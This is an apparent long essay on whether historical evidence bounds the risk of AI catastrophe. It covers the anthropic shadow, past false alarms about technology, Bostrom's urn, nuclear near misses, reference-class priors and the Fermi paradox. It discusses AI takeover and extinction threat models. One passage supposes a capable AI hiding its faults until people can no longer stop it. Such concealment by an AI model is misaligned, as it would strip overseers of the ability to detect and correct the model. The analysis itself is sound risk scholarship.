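Much of the appeal of the case for the shadow comes from an analogy with a fishing net. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little about small fish, because her net could not have caught any. Similarly, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

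Thomas points out that Sarah knows both that her net has big holes and that she caught only big fish. Once she knows about the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from the catch, but she might learn something from the holes themselves. If she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small ones. Similarly, Jack knows that he is the nth person and that no eruption has been fatal. The second fact follows from the first, so it adds no evidence. But being the nth person is itself strong evidence against frequent fatal eruptions, because a planet that had them would probably never have reached an nth generation.

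How much we can learn from survivors depends on how they were chosen. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet, because he would have found some whether or not the diet prolongs life. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal.

To see which case is more like Jack's, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth's record and could have found that life there had ended, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about the Earth's history, until they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves each of them with the same two possibilities about who they are,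 so learning which is true can't favour one value of P over another. Jack can therefore take the record at face value if Jill can.

To show that Jill can, Thomas compares her with Jacob, who flips a coin of unknown bias while his dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog has a known chance of barking, but it never barks. If Jacob had not been looking, the silence would suggest few heads, but he has counted the heads himself. Given that count, the chance of silence is the same whatever the coin's bias, so he can ignore the silence when estimating the bias. In Jill's case, eruptions correspond to heads, and fatal eruptions to barks.

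One objection to the comparison is that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people will ever live. On some theories of anthropic reasoning, the number of observers affects what a person should believe about ordinary chances. Thomas answers that people in normal situations should match their confidence to the known chances rather than defer to a theory about someone who has no idea who he is. He admits that this step is controversial.

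### Why the effects cancel

Thomas argues that long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, but that, given this survival, their observed frequency suggests a higher true rate. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel, so the best estimate is close to the observed frequency.

A small calculation shows the cancellation. Suppose Q is 10%. Jack looks back on 11 periods with one eruption, which life survived, and wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11.

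| | If P is 1/2 | If P is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 280 in favour of 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

If Jack took his survival for granted and used only the second row, he would lean towards the higher rate. Thomas finds this mistake in the 5.5-fold correction. Survivors on planets where P is one in two do typically find eruptions in only one period out of 11, but such planets rarely have survivors, so someone who finds that frequency is probably not on such a planet. Jack would also get the final ratio of 72 if he ignored the deadliness of eruptions and just counted eruptions in one period out of 11.

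Even if every eruption is fatal, so that Jack is certain to find none, he should still conclude that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but it would also be too low for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. Laplace's rule avoids the problem in both cases because it never gives an estimate of zero.

Thomas finds the same error in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans had lasted long enough to become observers, and asked what the length of the record added. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes that evidence, the original limits need no correction, even if becoming an observer always takes 200,000 years. Tegmark and Bostrom could likewise have reasoned directly from the fact that vacuum decay has not happened here in 13.7 billion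 years, which gives a minimum τ of 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a tighter limit than the 2.5 billion they obtained.

### Bets and rival rules

By then the anthropic shadow had become a common assumption among people who discuss extinction risk. The topic page *anthropic shadow* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, presents it as an established bias, though some of the forum's users had doubts. In *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022), a player of Russian roulette picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger and survives, and must then choose a gun for a second round. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 0.1% chance, because he must fire the dangerous gun once. If he could learn nothing from surviving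 the first round, he would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second.

Jonas Moss had defended the shadow in the comments but gave up his defence after this exchange. He concluded that he had been treating survival as certain when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do, which is incoherent.

Will Howard made a similar retreat in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose (2024) started. He described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Survivors must eventually choose between another draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard first argued that the players who reach this choice should distrust their evidence, because they have all seen misleadingly good evidence. He then simulated the game and found that ordinary Bayesian updating gave the best strategy. The runs in which players survive come mostly from jars with few red balls,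 and Bayes' rule already allows for this.

The two best-known theories of anthropic reasoning do not restore the anthropic shadow. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the same discussion, a commenter named Trammell compared the two in a world that lasts at most two years, where the chance of extinction after the first year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. For someone alive in the second year, both theories lower the probability of the more dangerous case from 50% to about 36%, the same result as ordinary Bayesian updating. A full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%.

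If the world might last a third year, the self-sampling assumption gives 40%, while the self-indication assumption still gives 36%. Trammell traced the difference to the doomsday argument, which holds that finding oneself early in history is evidence that few people will come later. Both figures remain below 50%, so survival is still reassuring under either theory.

The best remaining defence of the anthropic shadow assumes that there are very many inhabited planets, and that people must reason as if they were drawn only from observers at the same point in their planet's history. Some planets will then reach that point however dangerous eruptions are, so reaching it is no evidence of safety and does not correct the bias in the record. The assumption of many planets is reasonable, but it is hard to say what the "same point" would be for an alien species. Crisford asks whether it means 4.5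 billion years after the planet formed or 100,000 years after language began. He also notes that Bostrom, in his book *Anthropic Bias*, distrusts conclusions that depend heavily on which observers one counts. Ćirković and colleagues did not argue for restricting the group this way, and their correction fails without that restriction.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further, arguing that observers need no special rules because the same uncertainty about selection can affect any set of things. The examples of the roulette player and Jacob's dog fit that view well. But Thomas's argument that survivors can learn from their survival in the ordinary way does not depend on it, and seems strong enough alone.

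### New technologies and disasters with survivors

This conclusion offers limited reassurance about AI. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, but people faced dangers of their own making in hardly any of those years. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude any risk that has grown over human history.

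Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. They say people should also be slow to dismiss the danger from artificial general intelligence. An optimist about AI can therefore count the years since 1956 without an AI catastrophe as evidence, without discounting them, but cannot add the 200,000 years before them.

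The shadow also matters less for AI than its defenders might expect, because many of the feared disasters would leave survivors. In Ćirković and colleagues' model, an estimate of a disaster's chance based on the record can be too low by at most a factor of 1/Q, where Q is the probability that humanity survives the disaster. If an AI disaster that killed a million people had a 1% chance of going on to kill everyone, Q would be 99%, and the estimate would be too low by at most about 1%, even if the shadow were real. A permanent loss of control could also leave billions of survivors. To dismiss the absence of past AI catastrophes because of the shadow, someone would have to reject Thomas's argument and also believe that AI disasters nearly always kill everyone.

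## The record of past technologies

AI's history is short, so optimists often appeal to the history of other inventions. In a 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traced the fear of technology to the myth of Prometheus, who gave humans fire. Fire can burn down cities, he wrote, but it also kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilisation. Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a public debate that year. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared printing would make it lose control of doctrine, and that people once believed nobody could breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

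Some people argue that because people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI too. This argument draws on two historical claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that most warnings about technology prove false, but the evidence for this is weak. The second is that no technology has ended civilisation, which is true, but it is hard to say how far that bears on AI.

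### False alarms and survivors

Examples alone cannot show that most warnings are false, because someone who looks for false alarms will find plenty whether they make up a tenth of all warnings or nine-tenths. Critics call the argument from past false alarms the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after a social media thread in which someone inferred from old fears about coffee that AI would be safe too. They point to tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming as dangers that people feared too little. Even the coffee example is shaky, because the monarchs who distrusted coffee houses correctly expected revolutionaries to meet there.

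People who worry about AI also sometimes draw too much from a single example. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Leo Szilard, annoyed by a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can wrongly dismiss a possibility, but not how often this happens. Scientists have also dismissed possibilities correctly, as they did with perpetual motion.

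The optimists' examples are also a biased sample. Fire, writing, printing, trains and computers are all still in use, and people tend to keep technologies that prove safe enough. Passenger airships rarely appear on such lists, because the people who called them dangerous were right. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that passed some filter. A list of technologies that turned out to be safe can show only that people overestimated the dangers of safe technologies, so one would already have to know that AI is safe to apply that lesson to it.

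Even a fair sample full of false alarms would have a limited effect on the probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose people raise the alarm about every new technology, dangerous or not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing one should neither raise nor lower anyone's probability of catastrophe. A history of false alarms should lower Ben's 20% if he based it on the number of worried people. The history matters less if he based it on arguments about how AI systems are likely to behave, though an optimist can fairly reply that many earlier alarms also rested on arguments that seemed good at the time.

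### Counting the warnings

A few researchers have tried to count cases rather than rely on examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had acted against something harmless. They accepted the claim in only four. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

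One of the four was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base had fallen ill with a new strain, one had died, and three separate theories about flu cycles suggested that an epidemic was due. The government set out to vaccinate 200 million people and reached 40 million. The epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths. The other three were limits on food irradiation, the planting of extra corn in 1971 for fear that a blight would return, and warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to humans. So two of the four false alarms concerned natural diseases rather than technologies.

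Hansen and Tickner's finding of 4 false alarms in 88 cases is not a reliable estimate of how often warnings are false. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67%) that the danger was not real. This rule excluded mistaken alarms that governments never acted on, such as the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Most of the 88 cases also came from a few writers collecting examples of needless fear, so the cases do not represent warnings in general.

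Another problem, raised in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), is that the underlying study's criteria could classify uncertain or even nonexistent risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Their review is good evidence that critics of regulation often claim false alarms too readily, but it cannot show how often public fears are mistaken.

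The sociologist Allan Mazur checked the outcomes of 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, using a list that another researcher had published in 1977. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

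If 58% of Mazur's warnings proved valid, it is hard to argue that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies. But the figure can't be applied to AI catastrophe, because the warnings concerned dangers such as the pesticide DDT, which could harm many people without threatening civilisation.

Predictions of the end of the world, by contrast, have failed every time. Anyone able to count them was bound to find this, since a correct prediction would have left no one to do the counting. By Thomas's argument, the failures are still evidence, and they justify some distrust of the next such prediction. How much distrust they justify depends on whether the new prediction resembles the old ones, many of which came from readings of scripture rather than from engineers describing what they were building.

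### Trial and error

In a better version of their argument, optimists accept that many technologies were dangerous when they arrived, but argue that people made them safe by trial and error. This would explain why the worst fears did not come true, even if they were reasonable. It also fits the case of airships, because abandoning a technology is one way to correct a mistake.

However, the correction has often come only after people were hurt. By 1961 laboratory experiments had shown that the pesticide DBCP shrank the testicles of rodents. Manufacturers sold it widely anyway, until workers at an American plant noticed in 1977 that they could not father children. In Japan, officials identified Minamata disease in 1956 and traced it to waste from a chemical factory. The process responsible released mercury into the bay, and the company kept using it until 1968. The European Environment Agency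 reports 2,273 officially recognised patients as of 2011. The agency describes a more mixed response to vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic. Companies concealed early signs of harm, but the industry responded quickly once researchers published evidence that the chemical caused a rare liver cancer.

These corrections worked because most people were unharmed, someone noticed the damage, and the cause could still be removed. An AI disaster that killed everyone would meet none of these conditions, and a permanent loss of control is by definition impossible to correct. The argument from trial and error is therefore strong if AI systems will fail in small, visible ways before they can fail in large ones, but much weaker if a capable system could hide its faults until people could no longer stop it.

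### Bostrom's urn

Survivorship bias does not affect the claim that no technology has ended civilisation. Airships, DBCP and printing all support the claim, since civilisation survived each of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known argument that this record should still offer little comfort.

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

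Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are very hard to produce, but nobody planned it that way. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, a ban would have failed and individuals would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance. Devastation means harm at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all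 confident that it is false.

The calculation for years without a catastrophe also applies to the urn. Suppose inventors have drawn 1,000 balls, an arbitrary number, and none was black. If one ball in 1,000 is black, such a run had a 37% chance. Someone who initially thought that urn and an urn with no black balls were equally likely should still give the dangerous urn a 27% chance. If the dangerous urn is the real one, the next 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including a black ball. If only one ball in 10,000 is black, the harmless run had a 90% chance, and that person learns very little from it.

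Yet the same run suggests that any single draw is very unlikely to be black. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of the balls are black, and Laplace's rule gives the next ball about a 0.1% chance of being black. Bostrom's model is therefore a better argument for worrying about technology in general than about AI in particular. An optimist could accept the whole model and still put the risk from AI at one in 1,000, provided AI is no more likely than any other technology to be a black ball.

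People who worry about AI think there is already some evidence that it is dangerous. They point to features that earlier inventions lacked, such as the ability to pursue goals, or to the incentives around AI. Bostrom mentions a race in which the leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Suppose Ana starts with odds of 1 to 999 that AI will be catastrophic, as she would for any other technology, and then judges such features 100 times as probable in a catastrophic technology as in a harmless one. Her probability of catastrophe rises to about 9%. Someone who agrees with her about the whole history of technology could still disagree about the factor of 100.

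In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn analogy for a related reason. He argues that invention is not a random draw, because engineers develop each technology from neighbouring ones in steps they can explain. He also points out that luck is very hard to prove. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anybody builds them.

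Physicists have occasionally used theory to assess whether a technology could cause a catastrophe. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, commissioned a report on whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. The report concluded in 1946 that this was unreasonable to expect, but that further work was highly desirable. The physicists had a well-tested theory to calculate with, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Ćirković also grants that critics may think the full range of possible technologies is too complex to map.

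### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for both sides. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, although about 70,000 warheads existed at the peak of the Cold War. Counting from 1946, that makes 81 years without nuclear use by the end of 2026. Laplace's rule then gives a 1.2% chance of use in the next year and about 11% in the next ten.

Including 1945 would make the record one year of use in 82, and the rule would give 2.4% for the next year. There is a good reason to leave 1945 out, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But leaving it out halves the estimate, so the result depends on a judgement about which years are comparable.

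A simple count of years without nuclear war also ignores how close some of them came to one. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that lands on tails if there is no nuclear war. Sixty-six tosses that all landed on tails immediately would suggest a coin heavily weighted towards tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge first, as he thinks it did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nuclear war looks more likely than the count alone suggests.

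During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. According to the Wikipedia article *Nuclear close calls*, the captain thought the charges were real, feared that war had begun and ordered the use of a nuclear torpedo, but another senior officer persuaded him not to fire. *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study of such incidents, concludes that similar ones are likely to happen again. Because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions by using their own judgement, often against protocol, the study does not accept that a shared belief in deterrence is the only plausible explanation for the long peace.

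With near misses, one can split the yearly risk into how often they happen and how likely each is to end in war. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been ten serious near misses in the 81 years:

| Chance that a near miss leads to war | Chance that ten in a row do not | Implied risk of war per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.12% |
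| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.012% |

Ten near misses that ended without war make it unlikely that the typical near miss had a one-in-three chance of leading to war. But they hardly help to distinguish a chance of one in 100 from one in 1,000, so the yearly risk remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A near miss should raise estimates of how often crises arise, but if it passes without war, it should also slightly lower estimates of how likely a crisis is to lead to war.

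Even people involved in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of war at one in 100, while Kennedy put it between one in three and even. On Kennedy's lower figure, that crisis alone would add about 0.4 percentage points to the average yearly risk since 1945. Someone who thought the yearly risk was one in 100,000 should then raise their estimate sharply, but someone who had already accepted the 1.2% from Laplace's rule would have no reason to raise theirs.

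Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' theorem and other statistical reasoning to estimate the probability of nuclear war arising from a crisis, an accident or false warning, or the escalation of a conventional war. He put the total probability over the 66 years he studied above 50%, or about 1% a year. Some prominent scholars of international security, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability has always been very low. Lundgren's estimate implies that luck played a large part in the avoidance of nuclear war, whereas their view implies that deterrence or simple caution kept the risk low.

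None of these figures is a probability that civilisation ends, since people could survive a nuclear war. But nuclear weapons are still dangerous after 81 years, and experts disagree even about how dangerous they were in the past, so they do not belong on a list of feared technologies that proved safe.

### Two attempts at a prior for AI

Competitive forecasters usually begin with base rates and adjust them afterwards, a practice known as taking the outside view. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. Different ways of choosing and combining reference classes gave him probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 by 2070. His main classes for extinction, each adjusted to a fifty-year period, were these:

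| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills everybody | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
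| Known threats such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and there is also wide variation within several classes. For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gives the next threatening invention a 0.5/(n + 1) probability of causing extinction if the previous n caused none. His highest figure corresponds to about seven broad categories of invention and his lowest to about 80 individual inventions. Both figures are based on the same history, and they differ tenfold because of whether one counts, say, all chemical weapons as one trial or as several.

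Extinction may also be the wrong outcome to measure. Freitas-Groff separately estimated how much of humanity's present resources AI might come to control, by comparison with the share of land that humans use and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall between these figures and the ones for extinction. He describes the exercise as rough and does not want it treated as conclusive.

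In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted disasters rather than technologies. He found 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, so the chance of one in a given year is about 2%. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as frequent, which gives about a 5% chance of one in any 25 years. Within this range, a disaster's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills.

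Extending this pattern to extinction would give a one in 5,000 chance each year. At that rate, humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the pattern cannot extend that far. Past disasters provide a good deal of evidence about the risk of another terrible war or epidemic, but much less about the risk of extinction.

All of Steinhardt's 11 disasters were wars, famines or epidemics. People have invented many technologies and none has directly caused a disaster on this scale, so he concludes that a new technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate just by existing. He suggests looking instead for technologies that share features with the causes of those disasters. Pathogens copy themselves, and organised groups fight wars for land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and coordinate, and they may come to seek power, so Steinhardt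 thinks AI resembles the causes of past disasters more than most inventions do.

He also asked why predators seldom wipe out their prey. Prey usually evolve defences alongside the predator, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve. Human hunters escaped both limits when they reached new continents, because the animals there had not evolved alongside them and the hunters could eat other food when prey became scarce. By this comparison, AI systems that still needed people to supply their electricity and chips would be less dangerous than systems that did not.

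Whether any technology has caused such a disaster depends on how one classifies events. Steinhardt notes that most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas came from disease. Bostrom suggests that the ships and weapons that brought the colonists could count as a black ball for the people already living there, though not for the Europeans who invented them. An optimist who thinks of AI as a tool will look at what inventions have done to their inventors, while someone who thinks of it as a newcomer with its own goals will look at what happened to people and animals when a more powerful group arrived.

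### Whether any reference class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of these comparisons can support a numerical probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they place predictions on a scale according to how closely past cases resemble the new one. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for insurers. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events, and weaker still to extinction from AI.

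A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nothing similar exists for losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of this risk are guesses, and suspect they are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into the field.

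They also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show that her estimate of a very rare event is sound. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So even an excellent record on elections would not show whether a forecaster habitually overstates tiny risks.

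They add that scoring rules can encourage this habit. One common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which makes guessing high safer. That penalty could never be applied to a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they oppose restrictions on AI development that rest on estimates of catastrophic risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Their argument places the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a government but does not show that the danger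 is small.

Some people who fear AI accept that policy should rest on established science, but worry mainly that the science will take too long. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, roughly 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. They may have less time to reach one on AI.

Freitas-Groff answers the objection about reference classes more directly. He accepts that choosing comparisons can turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a comparison that suits it. But he argues that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that setting them side by side shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. In his own results, extinction looks most likely to people who give the most weight to what humans did to other animals. The worried participants in Rosenberg and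 colleagues' 2023 project started from the same comparison.

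## The empty sky and the chance that humanity is first

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory where everybody was. The Milky Way has hundreds of billions of stars, and its rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) estimates that other civilisations should have a head start of about 2.5 billion years if life is common and usually takes as long to develop technology as it did on Earth. They would also have had time to cross the Galaxy, since a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could do so in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

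That estimate comes from *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), which argues that AI makes Fermi's question harder to answer. Machines need no air or food and can lie dormant for thousands of years. Their makers can also launch many of them and accept that most will fail. So if civilisations commonly built superintelligence and it commonly spread to other stars, we should see signs of it, or it should already have reached Earth.

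The empty sky is weak evidence for either of the conclusions people draw from it, that AI is less dangerous than it looks or that AI destroys every civilisation that builds it. Civilisations that survived AI and expanded would be about as visible as an AI that killed its makers and expanded, and astronomers have seen neither.

### What the searches have ruled out

Anything that uses energy gives off heat. A civilisation that collected much of its star's light, with a swarm of orbiting solar panels known as a Dyson sphere, would glow in the infrared. If it did this around most of the stars in its galaxy, the whole galaxy would be unusually bright in the infrared.

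Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits on waste heat from civilisations in 19,617 nearby galaxies. Using the rule of three, they concluded that at most about 0.016% of galaxies could contain a civilisation that turns a fifth or more of the starlight of a galaxy like ours into waste heat at about room temperature. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object that this method can only limit the amount of heat and could never identify a civilisation. It also leaves out the galaxies that are brightest in the infrared, where a civilisation might be. They modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies in detail and found no unexplained heat. Because the sample was so small, they could conclude only that fewer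 than 2.6% of galaxies have Dyson swarms that use a quarter of the starlight.

Radio surveys give a tighter limit on a different kind of activity. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies contains a civilisation whose radio emissions rival the power output of a galaxy.

These searches could all miss a more modest civilisation. Ivliev expects advanced machines to spread quietly, as small probes that repair themselves and use little energy, because uncontrolled copying would be dangerous for the machines too. Crawford agrees that the searches are far from complete, but he also counts it as evidence that nobody has taken over the Earth in billions of years. If somebody had, no humans would be here to notice, but by Thomas's argument about survivors this does not cancel the evidence. Crawford sees only two good explanations,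 that technological civilisations have been very rare or that they are deliberately hiding from us (the zoo hypothesis). He thinks hiding is unlikely if there are many civilisations, since all of them would have to follow the same rule.

### Four hypotheses

The table compares four hypotheses about civilisations in the part of the universe that could have affected our sky. The last three assume that many arose before ours. The chances of an empty sky are illustrative, and the 1% allows for the possibility that astronomers have overlooked something. The last two columns show how two people with different starting beliefs should respond:

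| Hypothesis | Chance of an empty sky | First person, before and after | Second person, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity is first | 100% | 25% → 52% | 50% → 96% |
| AI destroys its makers and expands | 1% | 25% → 0.5% | 24% → 0.5% |
| AI destroys its makers and stays put | 90% | 25% → 47% | 2% → 3% |
| Civilisations survive and expand | 1% | 25% → 0.5% | 24% → 0.5% |

The empty sky is strong evidence against both an AI that kills and expands and a civilisation that survives and expands. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, because a galaxy full of solar panels would look the same whoever built them.

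The empty sky favours an AI that kills and then stays put over a civilisation that survives and expands, by 90 to 1 in this example. But a civilisation that survives and stays at home would leave the sky just as empty, so the comparison tests whether anyone expands and provides little evidence about who survives. It also matters only to people who took the stay-put hypothesis seriously to begin with. The first person ends up giving that hypothesis a probability of 47%, and the second only 3%.

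Both people become more confident that humanity is first. If it is, no one nearby has built superintelligence before, so the empty sky is no evidence of what happens when someone does. A person who thought AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity if humanity is first should still think so after seeing that the sky is empty.

### The chance that humanity is alone

The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. The filter may be one very improbable step or several. Humanity has already been lucky if the hardest step, such as the origin of life, is in the past, but if it is still ahead, most civilisations at our stage fail and we should expect to fail too.

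Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. These include the rate of star formation, the share of habitable planets on which life begins, and L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People often put in a best guess for each factor and get a large number, which makes it seem paradoxical that we have detected no civilisations.

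In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the paradox comes from treating those guesses as certain. In their simplest example, the chance that a civilisation arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from zero to 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10^43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors can easily be low together, which makes their product tiny.

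Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that the plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Using ranges like this for the uncertain factors, they estimated a mean of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before counting our failure to detect other civilisations as evidence, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

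The silence raises these figures by an amount that depends on what one takes it to show:

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a large survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The silence also changes Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of the separate factors, lowering the most uncertain ones most. Depending on the evidence, their median estimate of how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while their median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime fell by at most a factor of two. They therefore describe pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox as unfounded.

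This conclusion depends on their priors, as they acknowledge. It would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. If biologists learned that life begins on most suitable planets and often becomes intelligent, the silence would be much worse news about what happens to civilisations afterwards.

### Expanding civilisations and an early start

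Perhaps other civilisations are expanding now but are too far away to see. Hanson, Martin and colleagues modelled this possibility in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), starting from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early.

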